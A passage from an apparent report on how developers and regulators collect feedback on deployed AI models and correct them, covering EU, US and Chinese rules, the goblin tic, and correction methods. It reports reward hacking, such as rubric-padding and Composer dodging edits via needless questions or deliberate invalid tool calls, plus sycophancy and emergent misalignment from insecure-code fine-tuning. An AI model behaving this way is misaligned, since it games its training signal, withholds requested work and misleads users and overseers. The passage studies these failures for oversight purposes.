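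Deployers, the companies or public bodies that use an AI system in their work, have the opposite problem when the developer changes the model. Workshop participants said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check new features before they go into use. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw them from people who already have copies, so each deployer has to install any correction itself.

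Outside evaluators are less likely to have a commercial reason to overlook a fault, but they often have the least information. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. Participants also noted that outside evaluations are often one-off, so they can miss faults that a later update introduces.

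The hospital is therefore best placed to notice a fault and stop using the assistant, and the developer to find the cause and correct the model. An evaluator could check the correction independently. For this to work, the hospital needs to report the model version, the settings and an anonymised example, and the developer needs to tell the hospital which versions are affected and when it will correct them.

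### What the EU requires, and when

The EU's AI Act will require some of this exchange for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in areas such as hiring, education and credit, and in certain regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot is usually not high-risk. Most of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but six days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas of use and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

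Systems already on the market by those dates remain exempt until their designs change significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that keeps improving its product will probably lose the exemption sooner.

The main duty to collect information falls on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect, document and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* gives the purpose as identifying any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Article 72 isn't in the postponed chapter, but it will have little practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply.

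Each provider will need a written monitoring plan. The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template for the plan by February 2026. It now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance that includes a voluntary template, so some providers may have only three months to use it before their duties begin.

According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 20 AI Act Corrective actions and duty of information*, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the deployers where applicable. Article 73 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The general limit is 15 days, but it is ten days after a death and two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

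Providers and deployers have different duties for human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that people can understand their limits, resist automation bias, override their outputs and stop them. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities.

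Article 25 of the regulation is also meant to make information flow in the other direction. Anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access the system's provider will get. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell it about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

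Some high-risk systems continue to learn after release. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires their providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This could happen if a hiring tool gave some applicants unfairly low scores, managers rejected them because of those scores, and the tool then trained on the rejections as evidence that the scores were right. The article requires "appropriate mitigation measures" but doesn't specify them.

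One duty to correct a system already applies, and it isn't limited to high-risk uses. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent such images and "correct observed or reported misuse", so a provider can't ignore users' reports. Which safeguards are reasonable depends partly on how the provider distributes the system, because it has much less control over an open-source release than over a website.

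The same regulation makes the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. The office can demand access to a system, inspect the company's premises and order corrections. The company must then describe what it has done, and it faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply.

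### The code for general-purpose models

The EU also regulates general-purpose models themselves, whatever people use them for. Developers can rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and according to the regulation, such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity. The legal duties the code covers have applied since August 2025, and the omnibus didn't postpone them.

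The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models and "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Developers who sign it agree to look for evidence after release that such a risk has become unacceptable. Suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and rewards for people who find faults. Developers must generally also give independent evaluators free access to the model. If a risk becomes unacceptable, they must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess the risk again. This is close to a complete feedback and correction loop, but it would not cover a wrong answer about liver tests.

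### Changes approved in advance

A law that requires a new assessment after every significant change can discourage developers from correcting their systems. Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Recital 128* gives a change of software architecture as an example of what may require one. But for systems that continue to learn, *Article 43* exempts changes that the provider described in the original assessment and technical documentation.

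The United States has a similar rule for medical devices, including software intended for uses such as diagnosis. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application. The FDA's December 2024 guidance recommends that a plan describe each change, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and assess its benefits and risks.

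Suppose a company sells software that drafts reports on chest X-rays. Its plan might let the company retrain the software on images from new scanners and release the new version without a new application, provided that version detects at least 95% of the collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images. If the new version detects fewer, the company has to keep the old one. The company can't lower the threshold after seeing the result, and the FDA has already judged whether the test is good enough.

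This works well for changes a manufacturer can foresee. The developer of a general chatbot can't list every correction its users will ask for, but it could decide in advance which tests every update must pass.

### China's duties to handle complaints and retrain

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 15 requires providers to set up convenient channels for complaints, publish their procedures and response times, handle complaints promptly and report the outcome.

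Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report it to the authorities. A draft from April 2023 would have given providers three months to prevent such content from recurring, but the final version has no fixed deadline. Illegal content includes political material that the state prohibits, so the process used to correct dangerous answers can also be used to enforce censorship.

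The Chinese measures are unusual in naming further training as a way to correct a service, but like most of the EU rules, they don't require a specific check that the correction worked.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Collect feedback? | Act on it? | Verify the correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Main duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes, performance data | Yes, immediately if the system breaks the rules | Partly, through continued monitoring of compliance |
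| EU, intimate images and child abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 | Only implied, by the duty to correct reported misuse | Yes | No separate check, but safeguards must be reliable |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Voluntary | Yes, for systemic risks | Yes, if a risk becomes unacceptable | Yes, by assessing the risk again |
| US medical devices | In force | Yes, complaints | Yes | Yes |
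| China, public generative services | In force since August 2023 | Yes, complaints | Yes | Not explicitly |

The US rules on medical devices are the clearest about verifying that corrections work. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated an international standard, ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to investigate the causes of faults and review whether their corrections were effective. Even this standard doesn't specify how many reworded questions a company should try after correcting a chatbot. Google's narrow fix for its liver-test summaries would have satisfied a rule that required only prompt action.

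## Correcting the model and checking that the correction worked

Someone who decides to act on a fault can choose a quick correction, which usually changes the software around the model, or a slow one, which changes the model's weights.

| Correction | Usual time to take effect | What it reaches | How to undo it | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore an old checkpoint | Hours to a day | Everything that uses that model | Redeploy the newer checkpoint | Old faults return, and later improvements disappear |
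| Change the system prompt | Minutes to hours | One product | Put back the old text | Unrelated tasks may suffer |
| Filter or reroute requests | Minutes to hours | Requests that the filter recognises | Remove the rule | The filter blocks harmless requests and misses reworded ones |
| Add a stored lesson | As soon as someone saves it | Conversations in which the model finds it | Delete the lesson and anything derived from it | The model may apply it to the wrong case |
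| Fine-tune on corrected answers | Days to weeks | Everything that uses the new checkpoint | Restore the earlier checkpoint | Unrelated behaviour may change |
| Change a reward signal | Weeks to months | The next model, and perhaps its successors | Train again, or restore an earlier checkpoint | The model may find a new way to score well |

The times are rough estimates, but they fit OpenAI's same-night prompt change and day-long rollback of GPT-4o in 2025.

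A fault often needs two corrections. After the tenfold overdose, for example, the developer would first block answers about children's doses, then train the model to get them right. The block is a poor permanent solution because it also stops good answers. If it wrongly stops even 1% of 10 million daily answers, users lose 100,000 harmless answers a day.

A system prompt that corrects a fault in one product leaves the fault in place everywhere else the model is used. Harmful changes to a system prompt are limited in the same way. When Anthropic made Claude Code worse with a system prompt change in April 2026, customers who called its models directly through the programming interface were unaffected.

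### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a trivial fault that took months to trace. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

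Mentioning a goblin once in a metaphor is harmless. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression that has little to do with what the passage is meant to communicate, so identifying one takes repeated observations in comparable contexts.

The increase didn't look alarming at first. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI and its users noticed a larger one, and this time the company found where the mentions of goblins were concentrated. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality that produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

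The system prompt for this personality included an instruction to use playful language, which explained some of the mentions of goblins but not why they kept increasing from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

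OpenAI applied that reward only when training the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. The company thinks the habit spread partly because it reused the model's outputs as training data. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model produced more of them. When such answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to mention goblins as part of its ordinary style. OpenAI found many examples containing goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

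OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction told the model never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

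The instruction was a patch that suppressed the symptom in one product, while removing the reward signal and filtering the data were attempts to repair the cause. OpenAI made the difference easy to see by publishing a command that deletes the instruction. A developer can test any patch by removing it. If the fault returns, the cause is still there and the case should stay open.

Filtering out words may not completely fix the problem either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. This doesn't show that goblins would persist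 after OpenAI's filtering, but it suggests that the developer should check the next model's outputs as well as search its training data. OpenAI couldn't report such a check in April because GPT-5.5 had started training too early to benefit from the repair.

### Lessons stored outside the weights

A company that uses another developer's model usually can't retrain it, but it can keep a store of written lessons for the model to search while it works. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this on 97 simulated banking tasks. In each task, an AI agent talked to a simulated customer, searched about 700 policy documents and changed records in a database. It succeeded if the database ended up in the correct state. The agent worked through the full set of tasks four times.

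The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent kept no lessons. In the second, it found out after each conversation only whether it had succeeded, then wrote itself a rule about what to do or avoid in that situation. In the third, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The agent could save rules only after the conversation ended, which kept it from recording a mistake it was confident about halfway through.

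| Model and feedback | Success rate over four rounds | Tasks solved, first round → fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no lessons | 6.4% | 6 → roughly unchanged |
| Mistral Large, verdicts only | 10.3% | 5 → 14 |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 17.0% | 9 → 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no lessons | 24.8% | 22 → roughly unchanged |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 39.7% | 26 → 48 |

Corrections helped more than verdicts, but the improvements were less stable. After Mistral Large passed a task, it passed the same task in the next round 88% of the time with lessons from verdicts, but only 65% of the time with lessons from corrections. The comparison is slightly unfair, because corrections let the model solve harder tasks. A developer that retested each corrected task only once would often have wrongly concluded that the problem was fixed.

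Lessons can also do harm if the agent applies them to a situation that only looks similar. Of the 13 tasks Mistral Large had solved at least once without lessons, it solved 10 with corrections. Chance could explain the loss, but the researchers accept that a rule general enough to be useful can also be applied where it doesn't fit.

The lessons also worked for a different model. Mistral Large's success rate rose to 28.9% when given lessons written by Claude Sonnet 5, and Sonnet's rose to 31.4% when given Mistral's. A company could therefore keep its lessons when it changes models, although a wrong lesson would presumably carry over just as easily.

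These are good results for a correction that needs few resources, but the conditions were favourable because the feedback was always right and the agent faced the same tasks again. The researchers ran each arrangement only once, and they work for the company that develops the memory system.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested other memory systems on requests that weren't in the feedback logs, and they did badly. Qwen3-8B scored 49.2 without memory and between 43.0 and 47.5 with each of four systems. Stored lessons therefore seem best suited to situations that recur, such as a bank replacing a lost card, and less likely to improve a model in general.

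### How widely to apply a user's comment

Li and colleagues' own method, SLIFT, deals with a different problem. A user's comment may justify changing the model's answers for everyone, changing them only in certain circumstances, or not changing them at all. In the researchers' example, a user corrects a fact, repeats a length limit, asks for an analogy about kitchens and requests an unrelated poem. SLIFT first splits such a comment into separate points, then uses the original request to sort them into three groups:

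- **Fix:** every valid answer to the original request would have to satisfy the point, like the factual correction or the length limit.
- **Spec:** the point is one acceptable way of answering, like the kitchen analogy.
- **Null:** the point doesn't show how to improve the original answer, like the request for a poem.

Software then trains two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to the unchanged model. The first, called the Generalist, learns from the Fixes. During training, the original model receives the request and the Fixes, while the Generalist receives only the request and learns to match the original model's predictions. A second term in the training objective limits side effects by keeping the Generalist close to the original model's ordinary behaviour.

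The other adapter, the Specialist, learns from the Specs. It takes the request and the Generalist's answer as input, then either keeps the answer or lists what to add. If it lists additions, the Generalist revises the answer once. A developer could undo either correction by detaching its adapter, because the original weights never change.

This division depends on the task, not the user. For example, a request to make a pasta recipe vegan is a Spec, and the Specialist may learn when similar requests call for a similar change. Remembering that a particular user is vegan would require a separate store of personal preferences, which SLIFT doesn't provide.

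When Qwen3-8B sorted comments from real conversations, 19.4% of the points were Fixes, 42.9% were Specs and 37.7% were Nulls. A developer that trained its default model on every complaint would mostly train it on things only some users wanted.

On MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated users, SLIFT raised the average score of Qwen3-8B from 49.2 to 55.9 and of Ministral3-14B from 49.8 to 53.2. When the researchers trained Ministral's default behaviour on Fixes and Specs together, it scored 51.1, no better than the 51.4 it reached when they discarded the Specs. The Specialist also had to learn from examples when to leave an answer alone. Without such examples, Ministral's score on a test of following instructions fell from 69.7% to 57.6%.

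The gains from real feedback were smaller. When a reward model compared Ministral's answers with those in the original conversations, SLIFT raised Ministral's win rate by about one percentage point. One likely reason is that real users are less helpful than simulated ones. An AI annotator found fully usable feedback for 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of the real ones. AI models also sorted the comments and did most of the scoring, so a developer would need people to check whether the "Fixes" were really faults.

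### Narrow training can change unrelated behaviour

Suppose users complain that a chatbot is cold, and its developer fine-tunes it on friendlier answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models this way. They rewrote answers from real conversations in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same.

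The training made the models friendlier but less accurate. On questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Three of the models also went through the same training with answers in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, so fine-tuning alone probably didn't cause the increase.

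Many developers' regression tests would have missed this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates. Asking for warmth in a system prompt caused similar but weaker and less consistent problems.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports an even stranger side effect. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The resulting model sometimes praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. After the same fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about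 50% of the time.

Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. This suggests that the model learned about the intentions behind the answers as well as how to write bad code. Few developers would deliberately train a product on insecure code, but Betley and colleagues cite similar results from training on bad medical advice. A batch of answers "corrected" by careless trainers could conceivably do some of the same damage.

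In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They also note that the 20% figure comes from eight questions that the original researchers chose because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during training and found that the models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected training runs, a developer could have stopped at a checkpoint with at least 90% of the new skill and no statistically significant misalignment. Betley and colleagues doubt that stopping early would be enough, based on tests of a 32-billion-parameter model. The two studies used different models and measures, so neither settles whether stopping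 early is enough. Saving several checkpoints and testing each for unrelated changes still makes sense, since it takes little work compared with training again.

Passing these tests wouldn't prove that the problem was gone. One of Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopped models behaved much like its fully trained version when they gave it adversarial prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three mitigations reduced misaligned answers overall, but the answers still appeared in particular contexts, some of them entirely benign. The side effects also depend on the training data. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), training on insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice leads them to make directly harmful recommendations. Researchers still disagree about why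 narrow training has such broad effects, so a developer can't work out in advance which tests a particular correction needs.

### Why a training score stops being evidence

To know whether a correction worked, a developer needs a measure that it has held out of training. The training score won't do, because of Goodhart's law. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI grader's score is the sum of three parts:

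score = true quality + bias + noise.

Noise mostly averages out over many answers, but bias doesn't. Training raises the total, whichever part the increase comes from.

Suppose a grader is biased towards answers that look thorough, and a model writes three kinds of answer. Training gradually changes how often the model writes each kind.

| Kind of answer | True quality | Grader's score | Share at start | Share midway | Share at end |
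|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and concise | 70 | 75 | 60% | 80% | 10% |
| Wrong and concise | 40 | 45 | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| Correct, but with the key advice buried | 60 | 80 | 10% | 15% | 90% |
| **Average score** | | | 66.5 | 74.3 | 79.5 |
| **Average quality** | | | 60 | 67 | 61 |

In the first half of training, the score is a good guide to quality, because the model can raise its score most by giving fewer wrong answers. Once few wrong answers remain, it can raise its score only by padding the correct ones. The score then rises by another five points while quality falls by six. A developer that looked only at the score would think the model was still improving.

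*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar case, in which researchers trained a small model to answer medical questions, using a weighted sum of checklist points as the reward. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria of the kind it trained on, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on held-out criteria written by physicians. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. The same AI grader applied both sets of criteria, so the difference came from the criteria.

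The researchers could see the problem in the reward itself when they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. The final held-out score rose from 26.0 to 36.8 when the model had to satisfy whole groups of related criteria before it earned any points, and each group had a condition that could void it. The model still scored much lower than it had before training.

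Testing a reward signal before using it is therefore worthwhile. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that such tests caught three exploits in a draft reward, including one where fluent reasoning with no calculation earned full marks. A developer who has kept an earlier checkpoint can undo an exploit the model has learned, but loses the training done since then. For such developers, the paper's description of learned exploits as permanent is too strong.

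A different grader can also reveal the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and checked its verdicts with three stronger models. Among the criteria for medical questions that GPT-4o-mini judged newly satisfied since the previous check, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better training grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

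Even then, graders using the rubric preferred the trained model, while graders without it preferred the original. A developer should therefore keep some of the criteria, as well as a grader, out of training, because even a better grader can't catch faults the rubric leaves out if it grades only by that rubric.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends watching for the training score to rise while the held-out score falls. A constant bias in either grader, such as a held-out grader that is always five points stricter, can't cause that pattern, so the two scores don't have to agree at the start.

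Developers can also make a held-out measure less reliable without training on it, by using it to choose between versions of a correction. Suppose they prepare 20 equally good versions, and the measure has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring version will appear, on average, almost 1.9 points better than it is. If they keep adjusting the correction until it passes, they are using the test as a slow reward signal. They can avoid an inflated score by measuring the chosen version again on a new sample.

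### From a reproduced fault to a full release

Before anyone corrects a fault, someone should reproduce it, which can take many attempts. If a fault appears in one run out of 20, there is a 60% chance that ten runs will all look fine even if nothing has been corrected. The engineer should record how often the fault occurs, along with the model version, prompt and settings. Anthropic had trouble reproducing some faults in 2026, and now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version of Claude Code.

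After the correction, the engineer repeats the original request and tries variants of it. Twenty successful rewordings of the nurse's question about liver tests would be a better result than Google's critics found in January 2026, but would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% on similar wordings. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 successes. The variants should include different languages and long conversations, and the people writing the correction shouldn't see all of them in advance. Some should test for overcorrection. For example, if the correction banned mentioning pigeons, one variant could be a question from a pigeon breeder.

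Regression tests then check for damage elsewhere, and they need to be broad and large. The 3% drop from Anthropic's limit on message length showed up only in a broader set of tests. Detecting a drop from 80% to 77% of tasks solved, with 80% power at 5% significance, takes about 2,900 tasks per version, although running both versions on the same tasks usually reduces the number.

Anthropic found the harmful instruction through ablation, which means removing parts of a system one at a time to see what each does. It now plans to do this for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to run a broad set of tests on each model separately.

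Developers can also test their checks on faults they already know about. Anthropic gave its AI code reviewer the code change that had made Claude forgetful. With the related code available, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

The next step is to release the correction to a small, randomly chosen share of users and compare them with everyone else. If a chatbot gives 10 million answers a day, a 1% release covers 100,000. If users rate 0.6% of answers, the developer gets 600 ratings a day from that group. The developer would need nearly four days to collect the 2,300 ratings required to detect a rise in complaints from 1% to 2%. Rarer faults will often go unnoticed at this stage, so reviewers and AI graders should also check a sample of the answers.

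Anthropic has promised to gradually release any change that might make its models less capable, with a "soak period" of limited use before the change reaches more people. This period has to be long enough for faults to appear. A quick trial with constantly active users would have missed the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning after idle periods.

Throughout the release, the developer needs to be able to restore the previous version. Keeping the old checkpoint isn't enough if the system prompt or the surrounding software has changed since, so the developer should save all three together and practise restoring them. A store of lessons needs dated copies as well. The system that Tablan and colleagues used merges lessons and derives new ones from them, so deleting a bad lesson may leave behind others that were based on it. Restoring an old version also doesn't change the training data, so if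 answers from the faulty version have already gone into the next model's training set, as the goblins did, the developer has to find and remove those too.

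## Training continuously on live feedback

Testing a correction and releasing it gradually can take days or weeks. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, has cut the whole cycle to about five hours for its coding model, Composer. Software collects users' reactions, trains the model on them and deploys the new checkpoint. Nobody decides which complaints to act on, because the model is trained on all of them at once.

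### Cursor's five-hour loop

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the process in March 2026:

1. Cursor serves a checkpoint to people who use Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model.
2. The editor records how they respond, for example whether they keep an edit or send a dissatisfied message.
3. Software condenses billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these interactions into reward signals.
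4. The training software uses those signals to update the weights.
5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

Training on real use avoids two problems with the simulated environments where coding models mostly learn. Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can also sometimes tell that an environment is fake and then behave differently.

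Training on live feedback also has drawbacks. In a simulation, a developer can have the model try the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts. A live request allows only one attempt, so a complaint doesn't show whether the model did badly or the task was hard, and training needs very large batches of conversations to average out differences in difficulty. A failed attempt also wastes a real person's time. Cursor therefore trains Composer in simulation first, and uses live feedback only to improve a model that people already want to use.

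### Why the data should come from the current checkpoint

Feedback is about the checkpoint that produced the answers. Suppose an old checkpoint added needless comments to 30% of its code and the current one to 2%. Training on complaints about the old checkpoint would keep discouraging a habit that has almost gone, perhaps until the model left out comments that users need. The complaints also wouldn't cover faults that have appeared since.

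Training is "on-policy" when the model being trained generated the data. Jackson and colleagues give staying on-policy as a reason for the short cycle, since training on stale data would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Meta has tested a version of this idea on live users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two models from the same checkpoint, one on conversations from the latest version's traffic and the other on conversations from earlier versions' traffic. They then ran an A/B test, randomly assigning users to one of the two models. The model trained on recent conversations scored 10.6% higher on how much active users engaged with it and 1.6% higher on how regularly people used it. These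 are measures of engagement, so they don't show that the answers were better for users.

Reward models also go out of date. One that Meta trained on preferences collected up to September 2024 correctly predicted annotators' choices in 72.5% of comparisons from its newest batch of training data. On the next three batches, collected up to the end of December, its accuracy was only 56–58%, where guessing would score 50%. A company that updates its model every few hours but doesn't update the reward model could therefore be training towards outdated preferences.

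### What Cursor's results measure

In Cursor's A/B tests of Composer 1.5, live training increased the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Cursor didn't publish the underlying rates, the number of users or the margins of error.

If these are relative changes and 10% of replies originally drew a dissatisfied message, the rate fell to about 9.7%. Detecting that change with 80% power at 5% significance takes about 140,000 replies per version, which Cursor can probably collect easily. But if the improvement came in 20 equal steps, confirming any one of them would take about 400 times as many, or nearly 60 million replies per version. A loop like this can therefore improve a model over weeks even though nobody can show that a particular checkpoint was better than the one before. The tests before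 each release can catch a large regression, but not a small one that recurs in every cycle.

The measures are also close to what the model trains on. Part of Composer's reward comes from its edits, so the share of edits that users keep isn't clearly a held-out measure, and it can rise without the model improving. Suppose users keep 90% of the edits on 80 easy requests and 40% of the edits on 20 risky ones, for a total of 80 edits out of 100. If the model stops attempting the risky requests, users keep 72 edits out of 80, so the share rises from 80% to 90% while the model does less useful work.

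### Are reward hacks bug reports?

Training caused a similar problem in Cursor's Composer model, which learned to put off risky edits by replying to coding requests with clarifying questions. Asking is good behaviour when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function penalised bad edits and never penalised the model for code it hadn't written. The model therefore edited less and less often, and nothing in the reward would have reversed the trend. Cursor's staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate of editing.

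The other reward hack that Jackson and colleagues describe involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. When Composer made a real attempt at a task that was too hard for it, it often received a negative reward, and training made such attempts less likely. Invalid calls received no reward or penalty, so they became relatively more likely, and Composer began to produce them deliberately on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as negative. The company doesn't explain how it noticed the problem.

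Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk, because the model can exploit a flaw anywhere in the system that collects and scores data, but also makes it harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done. If the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. Each attempted hack then shows developers a flaw in the training system.

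This argument assumes that the reward captures what people want, but reward hacks arise only where it doesn't. Unlike a bug report, a hack also doesn't alert anyone to a problem, because it raises the reward just as a real improvement would. Staff noticed Composer's excess questions because they were tracking a separate measure, the editing rate. A user who gets one unnecessary question has little reason to complain, and can't know that thousands of others are getting them too.

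Live use makes some hacks easier to find, as Meta's twelfth version shows. A reward model trained on user traffic scored that version's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. But a second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time, and in the A/B test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two reward models, as a warning. As Cursor's argument predicts, users' behaviour exposed a failure that one of the training scores had indicated was a large improvement. This was possible because Meta wanted engagement, which software could measure within a week.

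Nie and colleagues also decided not to use predicted thumbs-ups directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. Users seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even one that leads to a good answer, so the prediction favoured long answers over questions. It also favoured flattery, because people often press the button when saying goodbye. Meta's reward would have encouraged too few questions, whereas Cursor's had encouraged too many. Each company found the flaw in its reward only by studying what the reward favoured.

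### Learning from the user's next message

Cursor reduces each reaction to a number, which throws away most of what a user writes. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, March 2026) presents a method that uses the user's words. It relies on the fact that a model can often correct its answer after reading the user's objection.

In their example, a user asks the model to answer only yes or no to whether water is wet. It replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects: "I said YES or NO only." The training software then puts the original request to the same model again, this time with the objection attached as a hint. It doesn't ask for a new answer. It goes through the old answer token by token and measures how much the hint changes the probability of each one:

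Aᵢ = log [ P(token i | request, objection, earlier tokens) / P(token i | request, earlier tokens) ].

If the hint lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.6 to 0.06, A is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the comma less likely after such requests. If the hint raises a token's probability, A is positive and training makes that token more likely. The researchers call this self-distillation because the model with the hint serves as the teacher for the same model without it.

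Researchers trained four small models on about 50,000 follow-up messages from 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. They also trained one of the models on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, random conversations |
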